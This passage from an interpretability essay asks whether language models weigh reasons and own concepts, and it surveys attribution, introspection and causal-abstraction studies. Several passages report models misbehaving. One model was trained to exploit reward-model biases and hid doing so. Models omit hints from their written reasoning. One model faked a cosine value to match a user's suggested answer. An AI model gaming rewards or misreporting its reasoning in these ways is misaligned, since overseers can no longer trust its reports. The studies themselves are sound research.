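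To find out, the researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's neurons. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together these favoured "Austin".

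This calculation describes the imitation, so the researchers tested its result on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it answered with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

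Texas was therefore an operative reason for the answer, although the word doesn't appear in the prompt. The Dallas features also supported "Austin" directly, so Texas wasn't the only reason. We can't tell how typical this case is, since the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In a medical example from the same study, the model comes closer to weighing reasons. The prompt described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Inside the model, the features for pregnancy supported pre-eclampsia most strongly, followed by those for blood pressure and then the rest. Features for a rival diagnosis, gallbladder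 or bile-duct disease, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits that rival diagnosis.

Several considerations thus supported competing diagnoses to different degrees. But a doctor who weighs a blood pressure reading will disregard it on learning that the nurse measured the wrong patient. If the model were told of such a mistake, and its blood pressure features stayed active but stopped supporting pre-eclampsia, we would have better reason to think that the model treats the reading as evidence.

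### Putting a number on a reason

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose a general way to calculate what each neuron counts for and against. They start with a set of sample inputs and treat a proposition as the set of samples in which it is true. A neuron's *reasons vector* is the list of its activations on all the samples. If $x_k$ is the activation on sample $w_k$, and $b$ gives the probability of each sample beforehand, the neuron changes the probability of a proposition $A$ to

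$$b_x(A) = \frac{\sum_{w_k \in A} e^{x_k}\, b(w_k)}{\sum_{k} e^{x_k}\, b(w_k)}$$

The strength with which the neuron supports $A$ is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{b_x(A)\,/\,b_x(\text{not } A)}{b(A)\,/\,b(\text{not } A)}\right)$$

A positive strength counts for the proposition and a negative one against it. Here is a small example with four invented pictures of digits, all equally probable beforehand:

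| Digit | Pen | Activation | $e^{x_k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | thick | 2 | 7.39 |
| 3 | thin | 1 | 2.72 |
| 8 | thick | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | thin | −1 | 0.37 |

The odds of "the picture shows a 3" start at 1. The neuron raises them to (7.39 + 2.72) / (1.00 + 0.37), or about 7.39. The strength of its support for "3" is half the natural logarithm of 7.39, which is 1, and its strength for "8" is −1. By the same calculation, it supports "thick pen" with strength 0.5, so one neuron can support more than one claim about the picture.

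Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits. For each digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it and changed their activations drastically. For every digit except 1, this always stopped the network from giving that digit. Making the network give a particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. They also found neurons in a small language model that counted for or against a film review being positive. Changing a few of them reversed about 98% of the model's correct judgements.

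On its own, the method's formula redescribes activations rather than finding reasons, because it uses only the activations and the labels. If we cut all the outgoing connections of the neuron in the table, it would still support "3" with strength 1, though it could no longer affect any answer. If we instead doubled its activations and halved its outgoing weights, the network would give exactly the same outputs, but the strength would rise to 2.

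The interventions provide the evidence that some of these neurons matter. The strengths, like a probe, help researchers choose which neurons to test. The film review result is weak evidence of weighing, though, because the neurons were in the last layer. A neuron there may promote the answer "positive" rather than represent a reason for it, such as praise for the acting.

### Explaining a sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other finds the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 into a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

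When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They checked that it had used the same two routes in this conversation. The explanation is partly right, since one route combines the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no sign that the model carried a 1. They suggest that it learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that its explanations imitate those in its training texts.

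The model has a useful abstraction that it leaves out of its explanation. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. It helps the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore relies on this state in very different texts, but its report of how it adds doesn't draw on it. (A natural language autoencoder might describe the state correctly, but that description would come from a separate model.)

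### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The model explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before answering can affect the answer. To test whether such reasoning mentions what produced the answer, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C when the hint is included, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

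When tests give models hints, the models acknowledge them in only a minority of cases, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives rates below 20% for the reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025. However, a model's activations often carry the information that its written reasoning leaves out. In an experiment described in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes applied to a model's activations after it had finished reasoning predicted its use of hints better than another language model that read all the reasoning.

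*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares runs in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning steps in these runs were almost as similar as those in runs that gave the same answer, and usually only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was an exception, since its reasoning changed with its answer. If nearly the same steps can precede both "yes" and "no", something other than those steps probably determined the answer.

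*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes that reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful if the prompt affects the answer directly. This is a good test of whether the written steps affect the answer, but it can miss a false reason. In one problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It couldn't calculate the cosine, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The hint therefore affected the final answer through the written 0.8, even though the text was false about where that number came from.

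The same model's reasoning was faithful when it had to find the square root of 0.64. It calculated the root of 64 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), several studies have found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. This makes sense because a model that can't solve a problem in one pass has to write out intermediate results and build on them. If a hint gives away the answer, the model no longer has to do this.

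Training can also teach a model to omit its reasons from its answers. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the program that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. The training also penalised the model for mentioning these biases, so when asked, it did not disclose that it was exploiting them. But features for the biases were active in its conversations, and suppressing those features changed its suggestion for the best soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables.

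### Planting a concept and asking about it

We seldom know enough about a model's internal states to check its reports about them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by inserting a known state. For "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activation for "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

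A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before using the word for it, and then named it correctly. Otherwise it might have inferred the thought from its own output. In one failure, the model reported nothing unusual, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said that something was odd. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted thought. Planting the same thoughts didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

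Two later studies repeated the experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

| Model | Noticed a planted concept | Also named it | False alarms |
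|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

Zero false alarms in 30 trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. At one of the best settings for Qwen, planting a concept also led the model to claim in 29% of its answers that it felt as though it had hands. It reported planted thoughts more often than that, but some of those reports may reflect a tendency to say yes to strange questions.

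The models were also much better at detecting a planted concept than at naming it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had planted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. Macar and colleagues likewise found that detecting and naming depend on largely different parts of the network. By default, some features promote the answer "no", and a planted concept activates other features that suppress them. Before the training that turned it into a chatbot, Gemma couldn't tell whether a concept had been planted. It reported one in 42% of the trials where there was none, about as often as it did when there was one.

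A model may also have information about its internal state and fail to report it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance. In two of the models, a probe on the same activations detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model that Ferrara trained for the task reported it almost perfectly. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a planted pain state changed a model's behaviour and remained readable from its activations, but the model hardly ever reported it.

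*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found one way this can happen. The researchers planted a concept at one of ten words and asked the models which word, if any, it was planted at. One group of attention heads affected whether the models reported a change, and another helped select the word. When the researchers restored the first group to its normal activations, the models reported far fewer changes, even though the second group still carried information about the concept's location.

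A model may need little self-knowledge to report correctly on its internal state. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences. At the best setting, the model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time. But in a version of the model with random weights, a probe found the altered sentence 37% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The network's design alone therefore leaves a trace of the change, and the trained model might only be detecting that trace.

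In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise the deeper objection that a simple rule could pass many of these tests without representing anything as a state of its own. The rule would print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation was unusually large. They also gave models prompts such as "You are obsessed with bread" without touching their activations. Two of the models that had detected planted concepts often reported an injected thought here too. Both models still confused altered prompts with altered activations when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer.

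This doesn't show that the models know nothing about their states. People can have a tune in their heads without knowing whether they heard it on the radio that morning, and Singh and colleagues accept that a system might monitor a state without knowing its source. The more important limitation for our question is that the reason behind an answer is usually not an anomaly. When Claude answers "Austin", nothing is anomalous about the features for Texas, so a model that can only detect anomalies couldn't report that Texas was its reason.

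Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model represents its reasons. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into an earlier reply by Opus 4.1 and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also planted "bread" in its activations before that reply, it tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer depended partly on its earlier states, not just on how odd the word looked. Accepting the word as intentional was still a mistake, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

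### Reporting what one has learned to prefer

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that a model can report which factors it weighs in a choice. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, to make choices for 100 invented characters. Each character's preferences were random weights on five attributes of some product. Suppose a character gives price a weight of −0.6 and noise a weight of −0.2, and is choosing between two washing machines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first has a price of 0.5 and a noise level of 0.9, and the second has a price of 0.8 and a noise level of 0.2. The weighted sums are −0.48 for the first and −0.52 for the second, so the character prefers the first.

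The model saw only the options and the correct choices, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state the weights and compared its answers with the weights its choices implied. Because the preferences were random, the model couldn't use common sense to guess the weights.

| Training steps | Match between choices and true preferences | Match between reports and choices |
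|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A perfect match would be 1. The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it chose. The researchers never trained it to make these reports.

They then looked for the difference inside the network. In models with accurate reports, choosing and reporting both depended most on layer 38. In models with inaccurate reports, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. The researchers suggest that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them in a layer early enough for its existing ability to describe things to use them. In a smaller model, restricting training to the early layers made the reports more accurate, as this explanation predicts.

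The model therefore weighs price and noise, and what it has learned about them can contribute to an accurate report. But the report describes a general preference, not the reason for a particular choice. A person may likewise know that they usually care most about price and still be wrong about why they bought a particular washing machine. The result also depended on the model, since after ordinary training smaller versions of Qwen3 chose well but did not report accurately.

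### How well people know their own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that hadn't caused their choices. In one, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In later experiments, other researchers swapped the option a person had chosen for another. People often didn't notice the swap and explained why they preferred the option they hadn't chosen. Claude similarly accepted "bread" as its own word.

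The position of the stockings affected the shoppers' choices, but they presumably didn't weigh it, since nobody thinks stockings are better for being on the right. They may have weighed the knit or the feel, as they said, even though neither could have decided between identical pairs. So a false account of what caused a choice doesn't show that a person weighed nothing. Likewise, a model's false account of how it adds doesn't show that it didn't weigh the considerations we can trace in its medical answers.

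People have reasons even though they sometimes report them incorrectly, so a model shouldn't have to report its reasons correctly every time to count as having them. A fairer requirement is that some true reports depend on the states that produced the answer, so that changing those states changes the report. The reports should also be more accurate than an outsider's guess. Nisbett and Wilson found that observers who had only heard about an experiment often suggested the same reasons as the participants, which implies that the participants were guessing too. The reports from Atkinson and colleagues' model are more accurate than an outsider's guess, because the model's preferences were random and no outsider could have guessed them.

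People's mistakes about their own reasons don't make models' reports more reliable, however. We know something about when to trust people, for example when they have worked out a sum on paper and can point to each step. We know much less about when to trust a model, and the tests with hints show that its written steps can look just as good when they are false. Interventions let researchers check a model's report more strictly than a person's. It is reasonable to use such checks before relying on a model's report about itself, but a model that fails one may still have weighed reasons and misreported them, as people do.

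## Designing an experiment that could decide the question

When researchers change one state and the answer changes, as it did with the features for Texas, they learn that the state matters, but not whether the whole network works the way they think it does. *Causal abstraction* is a stricter test because researchers have to match the network's activations to every variable of a complete algorithm. Miracchi Titus said this kind of evidence could change her mind.

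### Swapping part of one calculation into another

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain the method with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. For example, the answer is "yes" for two circles and two stars, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a moon. It is "no" for two circles and a star with a moon.

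An obvious algorithm for this has three variables. $B_1$ records whether the first pair match, $B_2$ whether the second pair do, and $C$ is "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ have the same value.

Here is a small network, adapted from theirs, that solves the puzzle. Its inputs are numbers, with 1 for a circle, 2 for a square, 3 for a star and 5 for a moon. The first layer has two neurons for each pair. For the first pair they compute ReLU($x_1 - x_2$) and ReLU($x_2 - x_1$), so both are zero if the objects match. If $d_1$ is the sum of the first pair's neurons and $d_2$ the sum of the second pair's, the rest of the network computes

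$$y = |d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)$$

and answers "yes" if $y$ is zero or less. The proposed map reads $B_1$ as "match" if the first pair's neurons are both zero, and $B_2$ in the same way from the other two.

To test the map, researchers use an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input, called the base, but replace some activations with the values they had for another input, called the source. Suppose the base is circle, circle, star, moon. Then $d_1$ is 0, $d_2$ is 2 and $y$ is 0.02, so the answer is "no". The source begins with a circle and a square, which give $d_1$ = 1. If we copy the activations of the first pair's neurons from the source into the base, $y$ becomes 1 − 0.99 × 3 = −1.97 and the answer changes to "yes". The algorithm also gives "yes" after the same swap, because $B_1$ changes to "differ" and $B_2$ is already "differ".

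Now suppose someone claims that the same two neurons store the first object. If the source begins with two squares, the swap should then turn the base's first pair into a square and a circle, and the output should become "yes". But two squares leave both neurons at zero, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs "no", which shows that the claim is wrong.

The general definition requires this kind of agreement for every intervention in a chosen set:

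$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ translates $i$ into an intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Researchers must get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate its resulting state, or translate the intervention first and then apply it to the algorithm.

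In practice they test a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

If they agree after 940 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 0.94. For a yes-or-no question, guessing would give about 0.5.

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the puzzle matched the three-variable algorithm only after researchers rotated its activation space so that the variables corresponded to directions. Researchers usually find such a rotation with *distributed alignment search*, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the rotation until swaps produce the algorithm's answers. The rotation may therefore succeed for the same bad reason as a powerful probe, by performing computation that is then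 wrongly credited to the network.

### A map that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem has no limit if the map can be any reversible function. In that case, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, though it may be infinitely long, as the list of all texts is.
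- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

These assumptions are fairly mild, but the second causes most of the problem. If every input has its own activation, an unrestricted map can identify the input from its activation, as in a lookup table. It can then compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap and choose an activation that makes the later layers give that answer.

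Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the puzzle with the pairs, their most complex map reached an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights. In another test, a language model read a story in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and had to name the recipient, Juana. The maps reached 100% on models with random weights. The maps could also match the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task.

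But the IIA was low when the test stories had different names from the training stories. The map had apparently learned particular names rather than how the model chose between them. Linear maps also gave more sensible results, because their accuracy on one model rose at about the same time as the model learned the task. Restricting the search to linear maps therefore helps, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to find out.

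Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that connect two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $g$, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and $v$, which is −1 for a singular verb and 1 for a plural one. The later layers use only $v$. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so both get a singular verb.

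A linear map can describe the same activation by $g$ and $v - g$, which for "the man" are −1 and 0. If we swap in the woman's value of $g$ and keep $v - g$ at 0, then $v$ becomes 1 and the model produces a plural verb. Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses it for that. The researchers found this false connection in a real language model, Pythia-1b, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

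The researchers found a more tempting example in Llama 3.1 8B. To add 27 and 64, people carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If the model does too, swapping in the state for "no carry" should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found two directions that seemed to control the carry. But removing them lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depends on them.

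### Many explanations of one small network

False matches can also arise without trained maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could search through the possible explanations directly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exactly one of A and B is true". A network can compute this in several ways, such as checking that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, or checking whether either "A without B" or "B without A" is true.

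The researchers tested two algorithms on this network and found 159 ways to map them onto its neurons with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They also looked first for parts of the network that could compute the function alone, then for ways to interpret each part as a set of logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Larger networks had more perfect mappings, with the median rising from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

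These totals make the conflict look somewhat larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network could do the same calculation twice. The function also has only four possible inputs (apart from a little random noise), so few cases could distinguish one explanation from another. When the researchers trained a network to compute up to four functions at once, the number of explanations fell.

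Researchers disagree about whether a network has only one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that it has a single ideal explanation, which has to match its internal steps as well as its outputs. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and would judge a division by how well it helps us understand, predict and change what the network does.

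Geiger and colleagues accept the strange result that a network implements every suitable algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. They reply that most of these matches explain very little, because a good explanation also predicts what the network will do with new inputs and after further training. For example, a child who solves the puzzle with the three-variable algorithm should also be able to solve it with arrows instead of shapes.

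*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing each explanation against explicit rivals, beginning with a network that has random weights. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) On either view of uniqueness, then, it makes sense to look for inputs on which rival explanations make different predictions, and not to use those inputs when searching for an explanation.

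### Beetles with two taxonomies

In an invented world, researchers could do this with full control over what a network learns from. Suppose each beetle on an island is given a whole number from 1 to 9 for its legs, antennae, wings and weight. The leg and antenna numbers always differ, as do the wing and weight numbers. The island's naturalists call a beetle a "tolo" if its leg number is higher than its antenna number and a "merin" otherwise. A rival taxonomy instead sorts beetles by whether the wing number is higher than the weight number. There are 72 × 72 = 5,184 possible beetles, and the two taxonomies agree on exactly half of them.

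The researchers would train small transformers on 2,000 of the 2,592 beetles on which the taxonomies agree, and keep the other 592 for an ordinary test. From a beetle's measurements, a network has to predict whether it lives in trees or on the ground, whether birds or frogs hunt it, and whether it survives floods. In training, all tolos live in trees, are hunted by birds and survive floods, while all merins live on the ground, are hunted by frogs and don't survive floods. The 2,592 disputed beetles never appear in training, so the training data favours neither taxonomy. Neither is easier to learn, since each compares two numbers.

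The network might also learn a third rule, which adds the two differences together:

| Legs, antennae, wings, weight | Naturalists' rule | Rival rule | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 8, 4 (in training) | trees | trees | 5 + 4 = 9, trees |
| 9, 1, 4, 5 (disputed) | trees | ground | 8 − 1 = 7, trees |
| 6, 5, 3, 7 (disputed) | trees | ground | 1 − 4 = −3, ground |

This third rule is quite likely, because training strengthens every weight that helps, as it did in the miniature neuron. It is also close to what simple word counts would predict. About five eighths of training beetles with legs of 6 live in trees, compared with only about a quarter of those with wings of 3 and about a quarter of those with a weight of 7. The counts therefore make the ground more likely for the last beetle in the table. To answer Miracchi Titus's objection about rival causal models, the researchers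 should build a model from such counts and test it alongside the others.

The experiment would use three groups of 50 networks, each network with different starting weights. The *silent* group would get only measurements and facts. For the *named* group, half the records would also include the word "tolo" or "merin". For the *explained* group, half the records would include both the word and the naturalists' reason for it, such as "legs longer than antennae, so tolo". For half of the explained networks, the naturalists would classify by wings and weight instead.

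### Four measurements

To measure **use**, the researchers propose an algorithm in which one variable, the beetle's kind, determines all three facts. They search for this variable using only a rotation, the training beetles, and the question about trees or ground. Then they swap the state between beetles not used in the search and check the answers about hunters and floods too. As controls, they repeat the search on networks with random weights and on networks trained with the facts shuffled among the beetles. They also remove the state, as with the supposed carry in Llama, to see whether the network needs it. Removing it should ruin all three answers without affecting an unrelated task, such as repeating a beetle's catalogue number.

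For **boundary**, the experimenters copy the state from each disputed beetle into an ordinary one. The two taxonomies always predict opposite answers, so their IIAs add up to 1 and they can't both pass. If each scores about 0.5, the network is probably using another rule. For example, a rule that adds the differences would match the naturalists' taxonomy on 1,092 disputed beetles, match the rival taxonomy on another 1,092, and give a tie on 408.

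The researchers may not have thought of the right rule. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that causal abstraction tests a hypothesis that the researcher supplies. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. The researchers could use one to find candidate rules from half of the disputed beetles, then test those rules on the other half. The explained networks are the control, because they show whether the boundary moves when the naturalists give a different reason.

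Testing **origin** requires comparing the groups. A silent network never receives a name for a kind or a statement that one measurement is larger than another. If it forms the state anyway, it can't have copied the state from such descriptions. The networks with shuffled facts show whether the state depends on learning about the beetles or appears in any network with these inputs. The researchers do give a silent network some help by choosing the four measurements and arranging the facts in two bundles, but they don't specify which measurements to compare.

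To test **acquisition**, the researchers freeze the weights and give the network a prompt describing 20 beetles from a second island, where beetles live in trees if their wings are longer than their legs. The prompt includes these beetles' homes, but not their hunters or their chances in a flood. The network then has to predict all three for other beetles on that island. One control shuffles the homes in the prompt. As a second control, the network has to beat a simple program that copies the home of the most similar beetle in the prompt.

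| Question | Result for ownership | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Swaps change all three answers as predicted, and the network needs the state. | Swaps change only the answer used in the search, or removing the state does little. |
| Boundary | One rule predicts both the state and the answers for new disputed beetles, whatever reason the naturalists give. | The state and the answers follow different rules, or the boundary moves with the naturalists' reason. |
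| Origin | Silent networks form the state as reliably as the others. | Only networks that receive names or reasons form it. |
| Acquisition | The network applies the new rule to new beetles and adjusts its answers about hunters and floods. | The network keeps its old rule, or does no better than copying. |

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes IIA as a graded measure, so the researchers would have to set a passing score. They should set it before seeing any results, for example by requiring an IIA of at least 0.9 to conclude that the network uses the abstraction.

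### If the results split

The four results could easily support different answers. Suppose the silent networks score 0.95 on use, and the sum of the differences correctly predicts 93% of their answers for disputed beetles that aren't ties. Suppose also that the state doesn't appear when the facts are shuffled, and that the networks do no better than guessing on the second island. They would have worked out an abstraction from data, with a boundary found in neither taxonomy, and they would be using it. But they couldn't form another one, which would be unsurprising because nothing in their training rewarded learning from a prompt.

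The sum is so close to the word counts that the answers alone would not rule out Miracchi Titus's explanation, but the swaps could count against it. A model built from counts adds up the evidence about trees, birds and floods separately, so we would have no reason to expect a state found through the question about trees to also control the answer about floods. If that state does control both answers, a single variable for the kind of beetle is the better explanation.

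A large language model trained further on the explained records might produce the opposite split. It could use the naturalists' distinction and learn the second island's rule from the prompt, but draw the boundary wherever the naturalists put it, much like a person who learned about purgatory from a sermon. Adding the four results into one ownership score would hide this difference.

### Which sceptical premises are at stake

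Some sceptics claim that no network trained on statistics could have a certain kind of state, and one clear counterexample would refute that. If a swap from a disputed beetle changes all three answers as predicted, that is evidence against the premise that a network's steps are only associations, because that combination of measurements never occurred in training. If a network follows a strict comparison even when the word counts point the other way, those counts don't explain its answers. And if the silent networks, which learn without descriptions, also form the state, then a network doesn't need human descriptions to form a category. AlphaZero had already made that likely for chess, but here researchers could compare otherwise identical networks that learned the same facts with and without descriptions.

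Other results could support the sceptics on some of these points. If the silent networks answer well but no rotation reveals a state that passes the tests, their success may depend on many local rules, or on a state that isn't linear. If only the explained networks pass, inheritance would better explain this kind of abstraction. Either result would apply only to small networks and invented beetles, and researchers would need to repeat the tests on a large language model before drawing the same conclusion about it.

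The argument from grounding would survive any result, because no network could have a connection to beetles that don't exist.

The experiment also cannot refute the normative premises about defending claims and justifying rulings, or the premise that thinkers must be mostly rational. A swap can show that an answer depends on a beetle's wings, but not that the network has taken on a responsibility to defend the answer.

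Finally, some people may hold that having a concept requires conscious experience. They could accept all these results and still deny that the network has a concept of a tolo, because the experiment measures what the network's states do, not whether the network experiences anything.
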